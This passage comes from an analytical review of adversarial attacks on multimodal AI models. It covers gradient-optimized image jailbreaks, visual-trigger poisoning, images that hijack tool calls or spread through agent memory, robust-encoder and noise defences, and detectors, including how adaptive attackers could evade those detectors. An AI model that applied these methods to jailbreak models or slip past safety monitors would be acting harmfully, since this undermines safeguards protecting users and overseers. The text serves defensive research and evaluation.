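The comparison with text was useful because it led the survey to suggest distracting puzzles before anyone had tried them on multimodal models. A comparison with image models could have corrected some of the survey's other suggestions, such as poisoning a model's training with images that contain a visual trigger like a watermark. Researchers had been studying poisoned image classifiers for years, and Jain and colleagues cite *BadNets*, a 2017 paper on the subject.

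Several surveys attribute the attacks to mixing different kinds of input. Xuannan Liu and colleagues write that models that process several of them create "complex interaction spaces", whose complexity brings new vulnerabilities. Jiang and colleagues refer to "unique challenges" that arise because the inputs depend on one another.

Daizong Liu and colleagues argue that combining images and text introduces kinds of attack that don't exist for models with one kind of input. But their first example is the adversarial image, which they say attackers can extend to models that also take text. This example better supports the opposite argument, that old attacks carry over to new kinds of model.

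Jain and colleagues cite the 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues for a similar claim, that the complexity of language models creates "novel and intricate vulnerabilities". That paper is about image classifiers, and it gives little reason to blame complexity, because a simple linear classifier was about as easy to fool as two deeper networks. A count of citations would include this one, even though the paper doesn't support the claim.

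The surveys have the same difficulty with reusable attacks. They list as a weakness "unique" to multimodal models that one altered image can work with many different questions, and they attribute this to the shared representation of images and text. In one of their examples, an image made without knowledge of the question lowered InstructBLIP's performance from 78% to 44.85%.

An attack can be reusable without a shared representation. In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the same small change could alter the labels of most images, on classifiers that took no text. Jain and colleagues don't cite that paper. It would have given them a reason to look for the cause in the encoder as well as in the combination of inputs, though it wouldn't have settled the matter, since it varied the pictures and not the questions.

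Several surveys offer a different explanation, that safety training covers text better than other inputs. Xuannan Liu and colleagues apply it to pictures of written requests, and Jain and colleagues apply it to jailbreaks in general. *From LLMs to MLLMs* gives a broader version, called mismatched generalization. These accounts don't rely on earlier robustness research. They are probably the right place to start for pictures of written requests, but they don't explain why tiny changes to pixels have such a large effect.

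### What a model inherits from its encoder

Jain and colleagues make the clearest use of earlier research when they discuss encoders. They argue that developers usually train an encoder on one kind of input before attaching it to a language model, so the finished system inherits the encoder's weaknesses. An attack designed for an image or speech model may therefore still work on the multimodal model, and better safety training of the language model wouldn't remove the encoder's weaknesses.

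The survey first cites Goodfellow and colleagues from 2014 and Carlini and Wagner from 2018 to support the claim that older adversarial examples can fool these encoders. Those papers showed only that the attacks worked on image classifiers and speech recognizers of the time. The survey later cites more relevant evidence from two studies of multimodal models.

Yinpeng Dong and colleagues tested Google's Bard with images they made using encoders they had full access to. Jain and colleagues write that the images "reliably" caused wrong descriptions, but their own table gives a success rate of 22% for Bard, 26% for Bing, 45% for GPT-4V and 86% for ERNIE. The chatbots clearly share some weakness with the open encoders, but only the rate for ERNIE is high enough to call reliable.

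The other study, by Xuanming Cui and colleagues (2024), had more mixed results than Jain and colleagues suggest. Jain and colleagues cite it as evidence that encoder weaknesses persist in the finished model, and add that the language part doesn't mitigate them. Their table lists a 90% drop in a captioning measure. But Jiang and colleagues report that, in the same study, the models' performance fell only slightly when they answered questions about the altered images.

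The effect of an inherited weakness may therefore depend on the task. The language model has to produce a caption almost entirely from the image vectors, while a question also gives it some indication of which parts of the image are relevant. This is only a possible explanation, and the question wouldn't necessarily protect a model from an image computed for that question. Results on classifiers therefore can't simply replace tests of the complete system.

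Jain and colleagues also make limited use of the inheritance argument when they match attacks to causes. Their tables list inherited weaknesses as a cause only for attacks that poison a model's training. For Qi's optimized image, they list the processing of visual input and the bypassing of safety measures. Their discussion of visual input does mention inheritance, but someone who read only the table would not see it linked to Qi's attack, where the argument is most useful.

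They apply the argument to sound in one sentence, noting that earlier researchers studied waveform attacks extensively and that the weakness matters more once a speech component feeds a language model. The jailbreaks they discuss just before this use spoken requests and changes of accent or language, which provide little evidence about whether models inherit a weakness to computed waveforms.

Even so, the link to earlier robustness research leads to two predictions. If the weakness comes from the encoder, systems that share an encoder should share some vulnerabilities, and an attacker should still be able to change what the encoder passes to the language model even if the language model's refusals improve. Neither follows from the idea that the attacks began with text jailbreaks.

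The evidence for these predictions is mixed. Malik and colleagues traced most of the damage from their attacks to the encoder, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that sharing an encoder didn't make jailbreaks transfer between models. Weaknesses inherited from the encoder better explain why a model misreads an altered image than why it then complies with a harmful request.

### Reasons to leave the older research out

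Page limits are one possible reason. *From LLMs to MLLMs* says it may lack relevant references "due to space constraints". But even a short survey has room for one sentence and a few citations. Jiang and colleagues had room for nine older papers on datasets, and space is unlikely to have been the problem for Xuannan Liu and colleagues, who list 176 references.

Survey authors also have to decide how far back to go. Jain and colleagues gave priority to recent work and included older studies where readers needed the context. A survey that also covered ten years of research on classifiers would be much longer and probably less useful. But naming the origin of the main methods, as Daizong Liu and colleagues do, takes only a paragraph.

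Some authors may have thought gradient attacks were too familiar to need a source, which would be reasonable in a paper for specialists. But Xuannan Liu and colleagues explain what an encoder does and how image generators turn noise into pictures. Readers who need those explanations may not know where projected gradient descent came from.

A survey can also lead readers to the older research indirectly, through the papers it cites. The surveys by Xuannan Liu's and Jiang's groups both cite the survey by Daizong Liu and colleagues, which names older methods such as projected gradient descent.

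An indirect citation leads readers to earlier research only if the survey gives them a reason to look for it. Xuannan Liu and colleagues accurately describe the 2023 attack by Carlini and colleagues as optimizing an image to make a harmful response more likely. A reader who knew about adversarial examples would recognize the method.

Jiang and colleagues write that Carlini's group crafted prompts to "manipulate attention mechanisms", the parts of a model that weigh different pieces of its input against one another. The attack actually adjusted image pixels. Their survey groups this attack with the image attack by Niu and colleagues but puts Qi's image under attacks on training. Although all three attacks used the same kind of gradient search, a reader of the survey would see two unrelated groups and have no reason to look for a shared origin.

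Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the earlier research, writing that several studies "extended traditional adversarial attacks" to multimodal models by exploiting weaknesses in visual encoders. But they don't identify the earlier attacks or say what researchers had learned from them.

### How much of the problem is new?

There is a strong case that jailbreaks using optimized images continue earlier robustness research. They use the same gradient methods, and some of the same researchers worked on both. Nicholas Carlini, for example, worked on the 2016 and 2018 attacks on speech recognizers, the 2018 work on blocked gradients, and one of the first jailbreaks to use an optimized image.

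Judging roughly from the table of attacks by Xuannan Liu and colleagues, about half of the attacks on vision-language models belong to the older, gradient-based line of research. Of the table's 21 attacks on these models, ten use gradients and one estimates them from the model's output. The other ten rely on written words, ordinary pictures, reworded prompts or conversation.

This estimate depends on what the survey includes, and some attacks, such as HADES, combine methods. Still, a survey that leaves out earlier robustness research lacks the background to a large share of the attacks, even if that research has little bearing on the rest.

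The attackers' aims have changed more than their methods. A classifier returns a label, so an attacker can only make it return a different one. A language model that writes text and uses other programs offers many more targets:

- Xiaohan Fu and colleagues (2023) used altered images to make a model call tools, such as a calendar, that the user hadn't asked for. Jain and colleagues list a success rate of 98%.
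- *Verbose Images*, as Jiang and colleagues describe it, makes a model write very long answers, which wastes energy and slows the service down.
- *Agent Smith* places an optimized image in the memory of one AI agent, from which it spreads to others as they interact.

Each of these attacks uses an existing kind of search to pursue a new objective. Results on classifiers can help predict whether the search will succeed, but not what a successful attack will lead to, because a classifier has no tools or memory and doesn't write long answers.

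Safety training is a more basic difference. An attacker can tell whether an attack on a classifier worked by checking the label, but success is harder to define for a safety-trained model, which can stop refusing without producing anything useful to the attacker. *From LLMs to MLLMs* distinguishes three standards of success found in the research: the model doesn't refuse, the answer is harmful and on topic, or the answer would substantially help someone do harm.

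It also makes the attacker's formula less exact, because making a target text more likely doesn't guarantee a harmful answer. No result on classifiers shows whether the model will go on to give one.

Jain and colleagues also point out that a multimodal model may treat words in an image or a retrieved document as instructions, whereas a classifier treats its whole input as data. This difference matters more for prompt injection than for jailbreaks, where the user often writes the request openly.

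The language model may also give some protection that a classifier lacks. Jiang and colleagues describe a study by Zefeng Wang and colleagues in which step-by-step reasoning made models somewhat more robust to existing attacks on images. Wang and colleagues then designed an attack against the reasoning itself, which cuts it short and can weaken this protection.

Attacks that optimize an image use an old method against a new kind of target. Earlier robustness research explains how attackers find the image, but research on safety training is needed to explain why the model then fails to refuse.

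## Do the old lessons about defences and testing carry over?

Research on image classifiers found that adversarial training, which trains a model on the attacks it should resist, gave real protection but had drawbacks. It also found that many other defences failed once someone attacked them with knowledge of how they worked. Both lessons seem to hold for optimized images used against vision-language models, but they help much less against written words and ordinary pictures.

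### What happened to defences for classifiers

Ordinary training looks for model parameters θ that make the loss small on the training images. Mądry and colleagues instead looked for parameters that make it small after an attacker has done the worst allowed damage to each image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

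The inner part of adversarial training is the attacker's problem, which can be solved approximately with projected gradient descent. The outer part is training the model. Each model update needs a fresh attack on each image, so training takes several times as much computation. The protection is also specific to the kind of change the model trained on.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at one conference that year. Seven worked by making the gradient useless to an attacker, for example by adding a rounding step or random changes to the image. The researchers defeated six of these completely and one partly. The two that held up were both forms of adversarial training. Mądry's version kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks with ε of about 8/255, where an undefended network keeps almost none.

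| Defence | Accuracy under attack, defence's authors | Accuracy under attack, Athalye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Compressing or rebuilding the image | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| Cleaning the image with a generative model | 46% | 9% |
| Coding brightness in steps, plus adversarial training | 80% | 30% |

The last defence did worse than adversarial training alone, so the added step had only hidden the weakness from the original test.

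For random defences, Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random versions t(x) of the image:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big]$$

To attack the resizing defence, an attacker needs only a sample of its random choices at each step. The defence's inventors had dismissed an attack over so many choices as computationally impossible.

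An attack like this is adaptive, meaning that the attacker designs it after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how the defence works. The defender has to show that no such attack can succeed, because one success is enough to break the defence. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break a later group of published defences, and in 2025 Milad Nasr and colleagues reported that such attacks also defeated most of the defences they tested on language models.

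### Adversarial training for encoders

Adversarial training of a whole vision-language model would be expensive, so Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, trained only the encoder. Their method, called FARE, minimizes

$$\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\| E(z) - E_{\text{orig}}(x) \big\|_2^2$$

E is the new encoder, E_orig is the original CLIP encoder, and z is any altered version of the image x within the budget. The new encoder learns to give each altered image the vector that CLIP gave the original. This is nearly the reverse of the encoder attack by Shayegani and colleagues, in which the attacker moves an image's vector towards that of a harmful picture.

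An earlier method trained CLIP to keep classifying ImageNet pictures correctly under attack, which distorted its vectors for other things. FARE needs no labels and keeps the vectors close to the originals, so developers can put the new encoder into an existing model without retraining the rest. The extra training took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA-1.5 write one of six chosen sentences, using 25 images for each. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, all 150 attempts succeeded with the original encoder and none succeeded with the FARE encoder trained at that budget. Their abstract says such hidden attacks are "no longer possible" with the robust encoder. That claim is too strong, because most attacks succeeded at 8/255 when Malik and colleagues tested a retrained version.

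Malik and colleagues also compared encoders on ordinary tasks. The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5 under their strongest attack, at a budget of 8/255. The caption score measures agreement with human-written captions and can exceed 100.

| Encoder | Captions, unaltered | Captions, attacked | Questions, unaltered | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 121.3 | 1.6 | 75.5% | 0% |
| Adversarially trained on ImageNet only | 77.3 | 11.3 | 57.9% | 13.2% |
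| FARE | 108.7 | 17.9 | 67.1% | 19.1% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 120.3 | 53.1 | 72.4% | 37.6% |

AdvXLCLIP-L is an encoder that other researchers trained against adversarial examples from the start, on a web-scale collection of images and captions. Using it almost eliminates the usual drop in performance on unaltered images, but much of the extra work has moved into training the encoder, and Malik and colleagues had to retrain LLaVA to use it.

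Some of the loss in performance appears only with degraded images, so a developer who tested only on clear photographs would miss it. As simulated fog went from light to heavy, the caption score fell by 14% with CLIP and 61% with AdvXLCLIP-L. For reduced contrast, the falls were 31% and 95%.

The strength of the attack mattered as much as it had with classifiers. Under a simpler attack at the same budget, the FARE model's caption score was 48.6, compared with 17.9 under the stronger attack, and the model with plain CLIP still answered 26% of questions correctly. Testing with only the simpler attack would have made both models look much safer than they were.

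Adversarial training can fail in a way that has no close parallel in the work on classifiers. When Malik and colleagues applied it to the rest of LLaVA but left the ordinary CLIP encoder unchanged, the average caption score on unaltered images fell from 100 to 55, and the model still failed completely under the strongest attack. The same training helped when they started from AdvXLCLIP-L. The language model probably can't learn to ignore an alteration if the encoder has already misrepresented the picture.

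Combining encoders doesn't avoid the problem. A model that used a robust encoder alongside CLIP had a caption score of 11 under a simpler attack at 8/255, compared with 76 for the robust encoder alone, because the attacker only had to disturb the weaker encoder.

### Do robust encoders stop jailbreaks?

Both groups repeated the attack by Qi and colleagues and computed new images for each encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues counted how many of 40 harmful requests LLaVA-1.5 complied with.

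| Perturbation budget | CLIP | FARE |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12 | 13 |
| 16/255 | 24 | 15 |
| 32/255 | 28 | 16 |
| 64/255 | 36 | 23 |

The robust encoder made no difference without an attack, as expected, because it doesn't teach the language model to refuse. But it made optimized images much less effective, even at 16 times the budget it had trained on. At 64/255, the image added 24 harmful answers with CLIP and 10 with FARE. The researchers call this test preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness, since such attacks are still improving.

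Malik and colleagues used about 1,200 text openings that tend to lead to offensive continuations and counted the toxic ones.

| Perturbation budget | CLIP | FARE | AdvXLCLIP-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 573 | 274 | 217 |
| 64/255 | 503 | 299 | 272 |
| 128/255 | 541 | 626 | 271 |

At the largest budget, FARE did worse than the encoder it was meant to improve on. AdvXLCLIP-L did much better, but the table has no row for unaltered images, so it isn't clear how many of its 271 toxic answers the attack caused.

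In the CLIP column, the count fell from 573 to 503 when the budget rose from 16/255 to 64/255. Every image allowed at the smaller budget is also allowed at the larger one, so a perfect search could never do worse with the increase. Athalye and colleagues list it as a symptom of a faulty attack when a larger budget doesn't bring more success. The cause may be the attack's objective, which rewards a fixed set of insulting sentences instead of toxic answers to these openings. Whatever the cause, a better attack would probably raise some of the numbers, including those for the robust encoders.

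The results for robust encoders are more reassuring about hidden attacks on innocent users than about users who want forbidden answers, who can ignore the limit on how much an image may be changed.

### Why readable words still get through

A robust encoder gives nearly the same vector to an image and to slightly altered versions of it. A picture of a written request is an ordinary image, not a slightly altered version of a harmless one, and FARE trains the encoder to represent it, including its words, just as CLIP did.

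Reading tests support this. On questions about text in photographs, LLaVA-1.5 scored 42.9% with CLIP, 31.0% with FARE and 42.3% with AdvXLCLIP-H, a larger version of the most robust encoder. A model that reads this well should still be able to read a FigStep picture. With the encoder trained only on ImageNet, the score was 9.8%. That encoder can hardly read, which is the only reason it might well resist typographic attacks.

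Weng and colleagues saw the same false safety in complete models. FigStep often failed on InstructBLIP because the model repeated the words in the picture, and on MiniGPT-4 because the model treated the prompt as a request to draw something.

### Adding noise to the image

Training a robust encoder takes time and money, but anyone who runs a model can add random noise to each incoming image. Malik and colleagues found that adding noise raised an ordinary LLaVA's performance under attack from near zero to about the level of models with robust encoders, with little loss on unaltered images.

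They attribute the effect to how noise moves the vectors of altered images. An image altered by optimization depends on a precise pattern, so noise moves its vector much further than it moves the vector of a normal photograph. The noise also moves the vector back towards that of the original image. The cosine similarity between the altered and original images' vectors rose from 0.53 to 0.71 as they added more noise.

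Athalye and colleagues broke random defences like this one in 2018, so it matters whether the attacker knew about the noise. Malik and colleagues tested this in part by giving the attacker the model's weights and having the attack average its loss over many noisy copies of the image, using noise of the same range as the defence's. The defence still helped. But they write that the benefit doesn't extend to attackers with full knowledge who adapt to the defence, and they recommend noise only where the attacker doesn't know what happens to the image.

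They call that setting black-box, although the attacker has the model's weights and gradients. A reader who saw the term in a survey table would assume a much weaker attacker.

They tested the noise on captions and questions, not on jailbreaks. The results may not carry over, because a jailbreak attacker wants a harmful answer and can use a larger budget. In Peri and colleagues' audio jailbreaks, noise helped less once the attacker planned for it.

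### Detectors

A detector is meant to recognize attacks so that the system can refuse to answer, without any change to the model. Most trained detectors learn from examples of particular attacks and often miss new ones. In *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025) set out to build one that works on attacks it wasn't trained on.

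Their detector reads the vectors inside the vision-language model as it processes a request. At each layer l, a simple classifier turns the vector e into an estimate of how unsafe the request looks:

$$s_l = \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(w_l^\top e_l + b_l\big)$$

The classifiers learn from plainly safe and plainly harmful requests, without any jailbreaks. Their estimates from all the useful layers form a profile s. A second small network learns to compress and rebuild the profiles of safe requests only. The system treats a new request as an attack if the error in its rebuilt profile ŝ, measured as ‖ŝ − s‖², is above a threshold.

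Liang and colleagues compared it with older detectors on six attacks, two of which use optimized images. They scored each detector by the chance that it ranks a random attack as more suspicious than a random safe request, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector would score 1.

| Detector | LLaVA-1.6 | Qwen2.5-VL | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
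| HiddenDetect | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| GradSafe | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| MirrorCheck | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| JailGuard | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| CIDER | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.48 |

A detector with a score of 0.98 can still raise many false alarms. Liang and colleagues set the threshold so that 90% of a sample of safe requests fell below it, which means about one safe request in ten would trigger the detector. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests and ten are attacks. Even if the detector catches all ten, it also stops about 1,000 harmless requests, and only about 1% of its alarms are real.

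The attacks were unseen in that the detector hadn't trained on them, but they were also designed without knowledge of the detector. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't anticipate adaptive attacks that manipulate the model's internal vectors, and leave those to future work. They argue that jailbreaks aimed at the model's output leave traces in its middle layers. An attacker who knew about the detector could optimise an attack to change the output and evade detection at the same time, because every part of the detector's score has a gradient.

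Detectors for image classifiers have a poor record. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten of them in 2017. Athalye and colleagues found that another missed adversarial examples that were classified with high confidence, even when the attacker didn't know about the detector. This doesn't prove that the new detector will fail, but its high scores are only evidence about attackers who don't know it is there.

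How well CIDER, one of the older detectors, performs depends heavily on the test. It removes noise from the image and checks whether the image then matches the typed request less closely. Weng and colleagues found it very effective against optimized images, with the average success rate of Niu and colleagues' images falling from 42% to 3%. But in tests by Liang and colleagues, CIDER scored 0.30 on Qi's optimized images for LLaVA, worse than guessing.

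False alarms probably explain much of the difference. A detector that blocks nearly every input will block nearly every attack, and the attack success rate doesn't count the harmless requests it blocks. On a test of normal tasks scored from 0 to 1, CIDER lowered Qwen-VL's score from 0.49 to 0.29 and LLaVA-1.5's from 0.31 to 0.19. Weng and colleagues suspect that CIDER rejects many clean inputs.

### What the surveys record about adaptive attacks

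A reader choosing a defence needs to know whether anyone has designed attacks to get around it. The surveys' categories don't show this. The survey by Xuannan Liu and colleagues groups defences into four levels by where a developer would install them, which doesn't show how hard anyone has tried to bypass them. Feng and colleagues ran the same six audio attacks with and without each defence, which can't show what would happen if an attacker changed the attack in response.

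The complete reference lists of four surveys do not include the 2018 paper by Athalye and colleagues. Those surveys could also have used the paper's warning signs to judge the defences they describe.

A survey's table of defences would be much more useful with an extra column on how each defence was tested against attackers who knew about it. It would show that the attacker computed images through the defended model for FARE, and that the attacker knew about the noise for the random noise defence, though those tests covered only captions and questions. It would also show that nobody had yet tried such an attack on the detector by Liang and colleagues. These three defences would look similar in a table that gave only success rates.

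### Why success rates don't compare

Survey tables often place attack success rates from different papers side by side. The number of attempts alone can make such a comparison meaningless. If an attack has a chance p of working each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts works is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of working, the chance of at least one success is 23% in five attempts and 64% in twenty. Gong and colleagues counted a FigStep question as a success if any of five attempts worked, while Qi and colleagues reported the share of all answers that were harmful. The same attack on the same model could score 23% by the first method and 5% by the second.

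Real attempts aren't fully independent, so a reader can't convert between the success rate per attempt and the share of questions answered after several attempts. Suppose a model always answers 5 of 100 questions and always refuses the other 95. The rate per attempt is again 5%, but twenty attempts at each question still get answers to only five. To compare two papers, a reader needs results for each question, or at least the same number of attempts in both.

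The choice of judge can change the result just as much. If a model refuses 60 of 100 harmful requests, gives real help with 15, answers 15 with nonsense, and only describes the picture for the other 10, a judge that counts every non-refusal as a success gives a success rate of 40%. A judge that counts only real help gives 15%. An attack that mostly confuses the model therefore scores much higher under the first judge.

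The choice of questions matters too, because models answer some kinds of borderline requests without any attack, and so does the effort put into the attack. Schlarmann and colleagues used 10,000 steps for each targeted image because the attack was much less successful with 500. A test that stopped at 500 steps could make the same model look fairly robust.

### One test for every attack

In MMJ-Bench, Weng and colleagues removed several of these differences by testing every attack with the same requests, models and two judges. One judge was GPT-4, which was given only the answer and classified whether it contained unsafe content. The other was a classifier from HarmBench, which checks whether the response answers the harmful request. The table gives average success rates over the six models.

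| Input | GPT-4 | HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Typed request only | 29.2% | 22.6% |
| Blank image | 44.5% | 39.9% |
| FigStep | 51.7% | 25.1% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 39.1% | 22.2% |
| HADES | 54.1% | 26.4% |
| Qi's image, no limit | 44.1% | 39.8% |
| Niu's image | 46.1% | 42.1% |
| Zhao's method | 42.3% | 38.1% |

GPT-4 ranks HADES as the best attack, while the HarmBench classifier ranks Niu's image first. Weng and colleagues think models often describe the harmful words or objects in a picture without doing what was requested. GPT-4 counts the description as unsafe, but the HarmBench classifier may not. This would explain why the two judges differ by about half on FigStep and HADES but nearly agree on optimized images, which contain nothing harmful to describe.

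As scored by the HarmBench classifier, no attack in the table beat the blank image by more than about two percentage points on average. Anyone who compared the optimized images only with typed requests would credit the optimization with an effect that a blank image also has.

Weng and colleagues mostly computed the optimized images on a different model from the one they attacked, which put these images at a disadvantage. The result is therefore about transfer, and it is consistent with the failures that Schaeffer and colleagues reported. It provides little evidence about white-box attacks.

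Some individual effects were also much larger than the averages. On InstructBLIP, a blank image had a success rate of 10.5%, as measured by the HarmBench classifier, while one of Qi's images reached 47.5%. That image came from MiniGPT-4, which uses the same encoder, so this may be a real case of transfer. On Qwen-VL, FigStep raised the rate from 4.5% with a blank image to 42%.

VLGuard, which gives a model further safety training with images, was the most effective defence overall. It cut the success rate of every attack on both versions of LLaVA to 0% without lowering their scores on normal tasks. On Qwen-VL, however, it cut FigStep's success rate only from 42% to 33%. AdaShield, which adds a protective instruction to the prompt, cut FigStep's average success rate to about 1%. LLaVA-1.5's score on normal tasks fell from 0.31 to 0.15 with AdaShield, although Weng and colleagues describe the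 defence's effect on these tasks as minimal to positive.

They report no attack designed to get around any of these defences, so the 0% for VLGuard applies to attacks from 2023 and 2024 in their original form. The six models are just as old. The 2026 comparison by Azulay and colleagues uses much newer models and also gives every attack the same requests and judges, but it mainly tests attacks. A benchmark that let attackers respond to each defence would be harder to run, because someone would have to design a new attack for every defence.
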